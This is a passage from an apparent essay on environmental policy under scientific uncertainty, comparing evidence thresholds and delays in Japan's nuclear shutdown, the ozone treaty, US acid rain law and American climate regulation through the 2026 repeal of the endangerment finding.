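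The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown. Closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths it caused should be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused. This makes the shutdown look worse. At about 4,600 deaths in four years, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima roughly every 14 months to save as many lives as it took. That calculation leaves out the chance of a far worse accident, the land and homes people lose in an evacuation, and the lasting benefit of any safety work done while the reactors were idle. It also leaves out deaths from the extra smoke of fossil fuels. When the study appeared in a journal in 2021, it no longer included the claim that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

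Some would dispute that Japan's nuclear shutdown tested the precautionary principle. A meltdown had just demonstrated the hazard, and the reactors were waiting for new safety rules rather than facing a permanent ban. *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, an article in the industry outlet World Nuclear News, noted that nine reactors had restarted since 2015. The study is better evidence about the harm from closing all the reactors at once than about the harm from acting on early warnings.

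*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimated a toll of nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, about seven times the national rate that the price study implies, and linked it to government energy-saving campaigns. It calculated that higher prices explained only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use. Most of the rest came from the campaigns, which set regional savings targets of up to 15 per cent and urged people to set air conditioners to 28 °C or use fans instead. Regions with higher targets had more deaths in extreme temperatures, especially in summer.

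The two studies reach different conclusions about summer, possibly because Neidell and colleagues looked only at prices. If He and Tanaka are right, most of the deaths resulted from how the government handled the shortage. It could have kept the reactors closed and still told elderly people to leave their air conditioning on, though it would then have had to find the electricity elsewhere.

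## Ozone and acid rain, two opposite orders of study and action

In the 1980s the United States joined a treaty limiting the chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer, before anyone had proved that they did. But in the same period it put off new controls on acid rain for ten years while a federal programme studied the problem.

### Four years from hypothesis to ban

The ozone layer, part of the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the gases in most spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers liked them because they do not burn, poison people or react with most other substances.

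In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then reacts twice:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, but the main CFCs last for 50 to 100 years, so losses would continue for decades after people stopped releasing them.

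DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress later that year that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. Like Kehoe in his pledge on leaded petrol, DuPont did not say who would judge the evidence.

In 1976 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFC emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer, with a plausible range of 2 to 20 per cent. It thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but advised waiting up to two years for better measurements. In March 1978 the US government banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. EPA's part of the ban was one of the agency's few early restrictions under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Pump sprays and other propellants were cheap, and many shoppers had already switched.

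### The stall of the early 1980s

CFCs were still used in cooling, foam and solvents. EPA announced in October 1980 that it was considering limits on these uses, but dropped the idea after Ronald Reagan became president. The science also seemed to be getting less alarming. The Academy's forecast of eventual ozone loss rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, as laboratories corrected the reaction rates in the models.

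World production of CFCs dipped after the spray-can bans, then began to grow again. Around 1980, DuPont cut back its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. Waiting therefore slowed the search for substitutes and added more chlorine to the air.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted such a hole. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low values, but the agency's software had flagged them as probable errors.

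### What was known when governments signed

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Six months later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA, published a reanalysis of the world's ozone measurements.

| Question | September 1987 | March 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Were CFCs building up in the air? | Yes, by direct measurement | Yes |
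| Could chlorine destroy ozone? | Yes, in laboratories and models | Yes |
| What caused the Antarctic hole? | Disputed between chlorine and natural air movements | Mainly chlorine from human activity |
| Had ozone declined elsewhere? | No agreed evidence | Yes, by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent over northern middle latitudes between 1969 and 1986 |
| Was more ultraviolet light reaching people? | Not shown | Not shown |

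Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole from southern Chile while diplomats finished the treaty. Measurements from the flights showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose. NASA announced the result two weeks after the signing. The negotiators had agreed to leave the hole out of the talks because its cause was uncertain, although the hole must have made them more worried.

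The US Senate approved the treaty on 14 March 1988, the day before the panel presented its results. Earlier that month DuPont's chairman had told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's results, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. By DuPont's own threshold, the wait for evidence had lasted 13 years. But it kept making CFCs into the 1990s while it developed substitutes.

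### How the treaty tightens

The original *Montreal Protocol* covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Richer countries had to hold their consumption of the CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. The cuts were modest, since EPA estimated that emissions had to fall by about 85 per cent just to stop CFCs from building up further.

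The 50 per cent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the voting parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. This rule worked much like a backstop date, because anyone who wanted to cancel the cut had to find the evidence and the votes.

The treaty also requires expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, beginning in 1990. The parties can use these assessments to adjust the cuts for any chemical already on the list. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing a large enough share of world consumption can bind every party, including those that voted against the change. No legislature has to ratify the change, which takes effect six months after the United Nations formally notifies the parties.

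In practice, an adjustment takes about eight months to come into force. The parties agreed on the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) in London on 29 June 1990, and they came into force on 7 March 1991. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1995), the parties adopted another set in Vienna on 7 December 1995, which took effect the following August. Adding a new chemical is slower, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. The amendment passed at the London meeting took more than two years to come into force.

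| Meeting | Final limit on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

The last two limits left exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Other adjustments have been much smaller. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, for example, changed "three point one" to "two point eight" in the formula that caps HCFCs, milder chemicals that replaced many CFCs. The parties tightened the HCFC schedule in 2007 and adjusted the HCFC rules again in 2018. In 2016 they agreed to reduce HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

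The Protocol sets dates on which governments must review the evidence and makes it easy for them to act on what they find. It is not quite a trigger rule, because it does not specify which finding would require which cut. It resembles the revisable first steps that Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger modelled for the climate, except that the first cuts stay in place if the parties cannot agree on a revision.

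### The slow recovery

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

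The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency, reports that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in recent decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American weather agency NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of cold wind around Antarctica. A NASA scientist estimated that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

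Scientists have also pushed back the expected date of recovery. In 2006 they expected stratospheric chlorine and bromine to return to the 1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they expected this in 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Some of the 17-year difference comes from better calculations of how long the chemicals last, and some from unexpected leaks.

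### Ten years of acid rain research

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from coal-burning power stations and vehicles, turn into acids in the air. The ecologist Gene Likens collected acidic rain in a New Hampshire forest in 1963 and published a warning about it with colleagues in 1972.

In August 1979 President Jimmy Carter recommended ten years of research into acid rain, and Congress authorised it in the Acid Precipitation Act of June 1980, according to the National Academies. At about the time the research began, in the summer of 1980, the United States also signed a memorandum with Canada accepting that the best way to protect the environment was to reduce the pollution.

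The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) brought together EPA, five other federal agencies and four national laboratories. It cost about $500 million and produced 27 large technical reports. Researchers were to find out where the acid came from, how far it travelled, and what it did to lakes, forests, crops, buildings and health, and to compare ways of controlling it. The Act referred to limiting emissions based on the results, but it did not define what result would be enough. In that respect the deferral was open-ended, although the research had an end date.

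Some scientists did not want to wait for that date. CBS News' *What happened to acid rain?* recounts that Likens and others briefed Reagan at the White House in 1983. A White House-appointed panel advised starting cost-effective emissions cuts even though nobody could yet quantify the ecological benefits. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, drew up a limited plan, but the budget director, David Stockman, opposed it because of the cost. In January 1984 Reagan asked Congress for more research money instead.

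Bills to control acid rain kept failing in Congress too. Cutting emissions would have helped New England and Canada but hurt electricity customers in the Midwest and miners of high-sulphur coal. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate Democrats and represented the coal state of West Virginia, helped block the bills.

The programme's 1987 interim report made it harder to treat the research as neutral. Its summary described the damage as limited and unlikely to worsen suddenly. It counted a lake as acidic only if its pH was 5 or lower, although some fish die in less acidic water. Many scientists objected that the summary was more reassuring than the evidence in the chapters, and the programme's director resigned.

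### How far did the study shape the 1990 law?

The politics changed before the study was finished. George H. W. Bush promised action on acid rain in his 1988 campaign. In January 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the Midwest's power stations, replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. In June Bush proposed cutting yearly sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, a cut that had appeared in bills for years.

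The Senate passed its version in April 1990 and the House in May. Bush signed the law on 15 November, and the programme published its final integrated assessment in 1991. Congress had some of the technical findings by early 1990, but the main target dated from before then.

The findings also gave little support for a strict law. In June 1990, Reason's *No Pap* reported that only 4 per cent of the lakes sampled were acidic and that researchers had found no evidence of harm to crops. Industrial pollution had caused most of the acidity in the affected eastern lakes, as environmentalists argued, but the damage was narrower than many of them had claimed. If Congress had treated the study as a test of whether to act, it might well have passed a weaker law.

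The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* gives the research programme more credit, presenting the law as its legacy. This is partly right, because the research settled most of the argument over whether power stations were responsible, and as it neared its end, opponents had less reason to ask for more time. But those effects are hard to separate from those of a new president and a new Senate leader, and the study probably influenced the law's details more than its existence or its target.

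The law capped power stations' sulphur dioxide at about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level. The government gave each station allowances, each covering one ton, and stations that cut their emissions cheaply could sell their spare allowances. A station that emitted more than its allowances covered had to pay $2,000 for every extra ton. The limits began in 1995 for 110 of the dirtiest stations and in 2000 for nearly all the rest.

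### What the sulphur cuts were worth

In 2005 the economists Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that by 2010 the programme would bring benefits of $122 billion a year at a cost of $3 billion. Power stations emitted about 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 2010, well below the cap. The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, which summarises a 2011 report to Congress, concluded that the programme had far exceeded its goals at a fraction of the predicted cost.

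Nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from people living longer, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. The ten-year, half-billion-dollar study mostly missed this benefit because it concentrated on lakes, forests and crops. The strongest evidence on fine particles came from large health studies published in 1993 and 1995, after the law had passed. The $122 billion estimate depends heavily on how economists value a longer life, but even a tenth of it would be four times the cost.

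Controls became cheaper during the 1980s, which defenders of waiting can cite in their favour. Deregulated railways began to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest at much lower prices, and economists persuaded politicians to try emissions trading instead of making every large plant install the same equipment. A law passed in 1983 would probably have cost more. However, even at twice the cost and with a tenth of the later benefits, controls in the 1980s would still have been worth about double their cost. The savings also had little to do with the study, since they came from the railways and a better-designed law.

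*The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, an article subtitled "Failing the Acid Test", complains that people applauded the trading scheme with hardly any critical analysis of its effects on cost, innovation and its own objectives. Ecosystems have also recovered more slowly than emissions fell. In 1996 Likens and colleagues reported that acid rain had washed so much calcium out of the soil in the New Hampshire forest they studied that its streams would take a long time to recover. Pindyck gave this kind of lasting damage as a reason for acting early.

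### Was ozone simply easier?

The five dates show a smaller gap between the two cases than their reputations suggest.

| Date | Ozone layer | Acid rain in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | 1974 | 1972 |
| Threshold stated | 1974, by DuPont only | Never |
| Threshold met | March 1988 | Not applicable |
| Binding rule adopted | 1987 (spray cans in the United States, 1978) | 1990 |
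| Rule in force | 1989 | 1995 |

The world took 13 years from a warning to a treaty on ozone, and the United States took 18 years to pass its sulphur law. A sceptic could attribute the five-year difference to circumstances. About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest could hope to sell the replacements. The EPA also calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the controls would cost. Sulphur came from hundreds of power stations, and the people who would pay to clean them up lived far from the affected lakes.

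This objection explains the spray-can ban well, because cheap alternatives were already in the shops, but it explains the treaty less well. The same companies made CFCs in 1982, when policy had stalled, and in 1987, when governments agreed to cut them. Good replacements for the CFCs in most refrigerators and car air conditioners were still not on sale in 1987. Companies had known of promising chemicals for years but had little reason to develop them until they expected limits, so the substitutes existed partly because of the rule.

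Utilities had known how to cut sulphur since the 1970s, by burning cleaner coal or fitting scrubbers, which remove the gas from smoke. West Germany ordered its large power stations to do this in 1983, and they removed most of the sulphur from their emissions by the end of the decade. In 1985, 21 countries agreed in Helsinki to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The United States and Britain refused to join, though the Americans did not lack the technology. The German example is awkward for supporters of precaution, because the government acted amid forecasts that its forests would die, and most of the forests survived. The rule's health benefits probably still made it good value.

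Coal-state politicians would have resisted controls even without a research programme, so the ten-year study cannot have caused the whole delay. But it gave them a respectable reason to wait until 1990, whatever researchers found before then.

One gap in the ozone treaty is a better test of its rules, because it involves the same industry and governments. The negotiators exempted *feedstocks*, ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. They expected only 0.5 per cent to leak and production to decline, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Instead, feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that leaks at this rate could delay recovery over the middle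 latitudes by seven years (range 6 to 11).

Feedstocks may be harder to give up than spray cans, since other industries depend on them, but factories can reduce leaks while still using feedstocks. The assessments published every four years also cover feedstocks, and the 2022 edition found larger emissions than expected. Feedstocks have no schedule of cuts that continues if the parties fail to agree. In November 2025 the parties postponed their decision on feedstocks, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported, and companies could go on using them as before.

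## American climate policy and two promises to act on the science

The United States has made two promises to act on greenhouse gases if the science called for it. President George W. Bush made one in February 2002, when he set a voluntary ten-year goal and said the government would do more if the country fell behind and the science justified it. The other is in the Clean Air Act, which requires EPA to limit a pollutant from new cars once it judges that the pollutant endangers people. Bush's promise never led to anything. EPA set binding limits under the Clean Air Act in 2010, then repealed them in February 2026 without arguing that the danger had gone away.

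### Bush's goal for 2012

In March 2001 Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that bound richer countries to cut their emissions, and dropped his campaign promise to cap carbon dioxide from power stations. A year later he offered an alternative that was voluntary for companies and based on greenhouse gas *intensity*, which is emissions divided by economic output. The White House fact sheet *President Bush Announces Clear Skies & Global Climate Change Initiatives* (2002) set the goal of cutting intensity from 183 tons per million dollars of output to 151 by 2012, or about 18 per cent.

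The fact sheet also contained a trigger rule. The government would respond with additional measures if two conditions were both met in 2012: the country was "not on track", and "sound science justifies further policy action".

| | Intensity on target in 2012 | Intensity off target in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Science does not justify more | No new measures | No new measures |
| Science justifies more | No new measures | New measures |

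Under this rule, the government did not have to act as long as intensity had fallen on schedule, even with conclusive proof that warming would be disastrous. The promised response was also vague, since it might include a "broad, market-based program", but the government could also have kept the promise with more tax incentives and voluntary schemes. Bush named nobody to judge the science and did not say what finding would be enough. He also had to leave office by January 2009, so someone else would make the decision.

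The goal was easy to meet. The climate policy group C2ES pointed out that intensity had fallen by 21 per cent in the 1980s and 16 per cent in the 1990s, when no such goal existed, as factories became more efficient and the economy moved towards services. GAO noted in 2003 that official forecasts already showed intensity falling by 14 per cent by 2012 without the new plan.

Meanwhile, total emissions could keep rising. Emissions equal intensity multiplied by output, so if the economy grew by 37 per cent over the decade, or about 3.2 per cent a year, an 18 per cent fall in intensity would leave emissions 12 per cent higher (0.82 × 1.37 ≈ 1.12), roughly what the government expected. C2ES calculated that the country could have met the goal with emissions 30 per cent above their 1990 level.

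An intensity goal does have one advantage over a fixed cap, which can look cheap in a forecast but become very expensive if the economy grows faster than expected. Bush's plan was also meant to make later action easier. It included tax credits for cleaner energy, money for research, and a promise that companies cutting emissions early would not lose out under a future climate law. That promise mattered because a company that expects limits based on its current emissions has a reason to keep those emissions high.

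But the register for recording these early cuts was weak. The 222 companies and other organisations that reported to it in 2000 claimed direct reductions equal to 2.7 per cent of national emissions, and nobody outside those organisations had to check the claims.

### What happened by 2012

In April 2008 Bush said the country was on track to meet the goal, and he announced a new goal of stopping emissions growth by 2025. By 2012 intensity had fallen by more than a fifth. The economy had grown by only about 20 per cent since 2002, and emissions had dropped by about 7 per cent instead of rising. Part of the drop came from the 2008 financial crisis, and part from cheap shale gas, which replaced coal in many power stations.

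The first condition was therefore not met, so the second never mattered. The science had advanced a long way by then. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, judged it very likely that human emissions had caused most of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century. Even if that finding justified further action, the 2002 promise did not require any.

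A target for total emissions would have been more relevant to the climate, but it would not have made the promise work, because the country would have met a target that allowed 12 per cent growth even more easily. The deeper fault was that Bush promised new measures only if both conditions held. Had he promised them if either one held, a scientific panel could have triggered them whatever the economy did.

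### The Clean Air Act's test

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that it judges to contribute to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or ..." (DLA Piper, *EPA rescinds greenhouse gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). Congress adopted that wording in 1977, a year after the leaded petrol ruling, to confirm that EPA could act before anyone proved an injury. The threshold is therefore fairly low, and EPA must set standards once it finds that a pollutant meets it. However, the Act sets no deadline for EPA to decide whether a pollutant does.

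In October 1999 nineteen organisations, led by the International Center for Technology Assessment, petitioned EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in September 2003. It said the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate to address climate change, and that it would not use such a power if it had one. It cited scientific uncertainty, the president's voluntary programmes, and the risk of weakening his position in talks with developing countries. EPA was thus using Bush's undemanding promise of 2002 as a reason not to apply the Act's stricter test.

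Massachusetts, eleven other states, and several cities and campaign groups went to court. In April 2007, the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that EPA could not refuse to regulate them for reasons unrelated to the statutory test. Scientific uncertainty would excuse the agency only if it was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", and then EPA had to say so.

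The Court left EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases were dangerous, and the agency was slow to do so. In December 2007 its officials emailed a draft finding to the White House budget office, where staff declined to open the email. In July 2008 EPA published a request for public comments instead of a finding.

Under President Barack Obama, the agency completed the *endangerment finding* in December 2009. The agency concluded that six greenhouse gases together threatened health and welfare, and that new vehicles contributed to the problem. The first standards followed in April 2010 and covered cars from model year 2012. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to EPA, upheld the finding in 2012. EPA later used this finding, and a similar one from 2016, as the basis for rules on power stations and the oil and gas industry, according to the Congressional Research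 Service's *EPA to Revisit Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*.

| Period | Months | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to September 2003 | 47 | EPA considered the petition |
| September 2003 to April 2007 | 43 | The courts heard the dispute over EPA's refusal |
| April 2007 to January 2009 | 22 | Bush's administration made no finding |
| January to December 2009 | 11 | Obama's administration made the finding |
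| December 2009 to April 2010 | 4 | EPA finished the first standards |

The binding rule came ten and a half years after the petition. EPA and the courts spent more than seven of those years deciding whether the agency had the power to act and whether it could decline to use it. EPA issued the standards four months after it made the finding. That speed was partly luck, because the government had just rescued two of the largest American carmakers, and the industry preferred one national standard to separate rules in California and other states.

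Scientists learned little of importance between April 2007 and December 2009, so Bush's officials and Obama's had nearly the same evidence. That makes it hard to blame the 22-month delay under Bush on ignorance.

### The repeal of February 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a review of the endangerment finding. EPA proposed to withdraw it that August, arguing, among other things, that the science was too uncertain to support it. The proposal relied on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticise mainstream climate research.

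The National Academies reviewed the evidence and reported in September 2025 that the 2009 finding was accurate and that later research had strengthened it. In January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court ruled that the group had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views.

EPA issued its final rule on 12 February 2026. The rule left out the scientific argument and stated that the decision "does not turn on scientific findings" about climate change. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) summarises the legal grounds on which the agency withdrew the finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency now reads "air pollution" in Section 202(a) as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, whereas carbon dioxide mixes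 throughout the world's air and warms all of it. EPA also said that, under recent Supreme Court rulings, a question as large as climate policy belongs to Congress.

EPA also argues that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to find a pollutant dangerous without setting standards at the same time. In 2009 it first decided whether greenhouse gases were dangerous and only later considered what standards would cost. If the courts agree, officials will have to settle the cost of controlling a pollutant before they can declare it dangerous. An evidence threshold is useful largely because it lets officials judge the danger separately from the cost.

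EPA gave a second reason for repealing the standards. It calculated that even ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change the world's temperature and sea level in 2100 by less than the normal variation in those measurements, while the standards would cost more than $1 trillion. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) objects that judging the emissions too small to matter is itself a scientific conclusion.

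The objection seems right, though it applies mainly to this second reason. A court could accept that the Act covers only local and regional pollution without considering any science. The calculation could also be used against regulating almost any industry in any country, since almost none has a large effect on the world's temperature by itself. A small change in temperature can still matter a great deal when everyone on Earth experiences it.

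The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026, the last day for filing legal challenges, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. Health and environmental groups and 18 young people had sued the day EPA published the rule. An electric vehicle trade association sued next, followed by Massachusetts and 24 other states and territories. Some challengers asked the court to hold off while EPA reconsidered, saying the agency had relied on modelling that the public had no chance to comment on.

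On 5 October 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to wait. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, it also denied the young people's request to suspend the repeal during the case, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The court has not yet considered whether the repeal was lawful. In September EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power stations. *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) describes separate lawsuits over that decision.

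The vehicle case may well reach the Supreme Court. DLA Piper notes that three of the four dissenters from 2007 are still on the Court, but none of the five justices in the majority is. If the Court accepts EPA's reading of the Act, later administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under it, however strong the evidence became. EPA has argued that the trigger never applied to this kind of harm, whereas opponents of a trigger rule usually try to raise the threshold or dispute the findings.

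### How fast did scientists learn?

People who wanted to wait for better climate science were often thinking of climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The more realistic models of the day gave 2 to 3.5 °C, and the committee widened that range to allow for what the models might have left out.

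The IPCC gave the same range in 2013. The range was hard to narrow mostly because of clouds, which cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat. Small changes in their height or extent make a large difference to the estimate.

Researchers made progress when they stopped relying on any one method. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. A very high or very low climate sensitivity might fit one of these but rarely fitted all three. The IPCC drew on this work in 2021 and narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4 °C.

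The table's last column gives the eventual warming if carbon dioxide had stayed at that year's level. It uses the standard approximation that warming equals *S* × log₂(*C*/280), where *S* is the sensitivity, *C* is the concentration in parts per million (ppm), and 280 ppm is the preindustrial level.

| Year | Likely sensitivity | Best estimate | Carbon dioxide | Eventual warming at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
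| 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 3 °C | 337 ppm | 0.4 to 1.2 °C |
| 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None agreed | 397 ppm | 0.8 to 2.3 °C |
| 2021 | 2.5 to 4 °C | 3 °C | 416 ppm | 1.4 to 2.3 °C |

It took 42 years to halve the range, and nearly all the narrowing came in the last eight. Over those 42 years, carbon dioxide built up so much that the lowest likely warming in 2021 was greater than the highest in 1979. The calculation ignores other greenhouse gases, the cooling effect of smoke and dust, and the slow fall in concentrations that would follow if emissions stopped. The ranges are also not strictly comparable, because Charney's committee did not attach a probability to its range, while the IPCC's "likely" means at least two chances in three.

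Between 1979 and 2021, the research mostly made mild outcomes look less likely. The bottom of the estimated range for climate sensitivity rose by 1 °C and the top fell by 0.5 °C, so it was no longer reasonable to hope for a sensitivity of 1.5 or 2 °C. As in Pindyck's numerical example, waiting could be worthwhile only if the damage turned out to be mild.

Scientists could say much sooner whether humans were causing the warming. In 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. It called human activity the likely cause of most of the recent warming in 2001, the very likely cause in 2007 and the extremely likely cause in 2013. A government that asked whether greenhouse gases were dangerous could have had a usable answer by 2001, or by 2007 if it was cautious. One that insisted on narrowing the warming estimate to a range of 1.5 °C would have waited until 2021. The Clean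 Air Act made regulation depend on the first question, which is a large part of why it ever led to a rule.

### Estimates of what the delay cost

In July 2014 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, reviewed 16 studies that compared prompt climate policy with delayed policy. The studies contained 106 pairs of model runs, and both runs in a pair had the same climate target but one started later. On average, a decade of delay raised the cost of reaching the target by about 40 per cent.

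That figure covers only the cost of cutting emissions, and it assumes that governments stick to the target however late they start. If they let the planet warm further instead, the cost comes from climate damage. The council used an economic model by William Nordhaus of Yale to estimate that warming of 3 °C instead of 2 °C would cost the world a further 0.9 per cent of its output every year. That share of American output in 2014 was about $150 billion.

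The council worked for Obama and published the review weeks after EPA had proposed limits on power stations, so it had reason to stress the cost of waiting. But the IPCC reached a similar result that year. It found that if governments put off serious cuts until 2030 and emissions stayed high, costs between 2030 and 2050 rose by 44 per cent in the typical model, with a spread from 2 to 78 per cent. Averages like these tend to leave out the worst cases, because a model that cannot meet the target after a delay produces no cost estimate.

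These reviews looked at future delays, while Benjamin Sanderson and Brian O'Neill studied past delay in *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* (2020). They used a simplified model of the climate and the economy to estimate how hard it would have been to meet today's temperature targets if the world had started cutting emissions decades earlier. Each later start required faster cuts and cost more, especially for the strictest target. Their alternative histories are idealised because they assume that the whole world acts together, which it has never done on carbon dioxide.

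The penalty for delay keeps growing because warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever released. Each temperature target therefore leaves a limited budget, *B*, for future emissions. If yearly emissions start at *E* and fall by a constant fraction *r* each year, they eventually total *E*/*r*, so staying within the budget requires *r* to be at least *E*/*B*. Delay raises *E* and shrinks *B*, which increases the required yearly cut. The table applies this formula to rounded IPCC figures, in billions of tons. The budgets give a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C and an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

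| Cuts begin | Yearly emissions | Budget for 2 °C | Yearly cut for 2 °C | Yearly cut for 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 28 | 2,150 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 2010 | 39 | 1,560 | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 2020 | 45 | 1,150 | 3.9% | 9% |

With cuts of 1.3 per cent a year, power companies could mostly have waited for old coal plants to wear out and then built something cleaner. Cuts of 9 per cent a year would force them to close many plants that still work. Waiting created this sunk cost, which is the kind usually treated as a reason to wait.

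### The case for cutting later

In 1996 the scientist Tom Wigley and the economists Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds made the best argument for starting slowly, in the journal *Nature*. They argued that the cheapest way to meet a given limit on carbon dioxide was to let emissions follow their expected course for some years and then cut harder. Power stations and factories last for decades, and it costs less to replace them when they wear out than before. Money invested elsewhere in the meantime would grow, new technology would make later cuts cheaper, and the oceans and forests would have longer to absorb the early emissions. The plan still required action during those years, because it depended on developing better technology.

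Bush took a similar view in the speech that launched his policy, published by the White House as *President Announces Clear Skies & Global Climate Change Initiatives* (2002). On the same day, he proposed binding caps on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury from power stations. He treated the climate differently because the science was less certain and "the technology is less developed". He said Kyoto would have cost up to $400 billion and eliminated 4.9 million jobs.

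The $400 billion is close to the highest estimate in a 1998 study by the government's Energy Information Administration. That estimate was for a case in which the United States made all its emissions cuts at home. President Bill Clinton's economic advisers had estimated $7 billion to $12 billion a year, assuming that Americans could pay for cheaper cuts abroad. Neither assumption was very realistic. The two estimates differ more than thirtyfold, for reasons unrelated to climate science.

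Later events support the point about technology. According to the IPCC, solar power and lithium-ion batteries each became about 85 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2019, and wind power became 55 per cent cheaper. A country that tried to run on solar panels in 1990 would have wasted a great deal of money. The 2014 IPCC assessment also suggests that technology can matter more than timing. In the typical model, meeting a strict target without carbon capture and storage raised costs by 138 per cent, about three times the increase from delay until 2030.

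The price of solar panels has fallen by around 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled, as manufacturers learned from production and built larger factories. Germany created much of the early demand by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China then built the factories. Countries that waited for cheap panels therefore relied on others to act earlier. Limits or subsidies in the 1990s would probably have brought the price down sooner. Webster's model favoured stricter limits at the start because of this kind of link between early policy and later costs.

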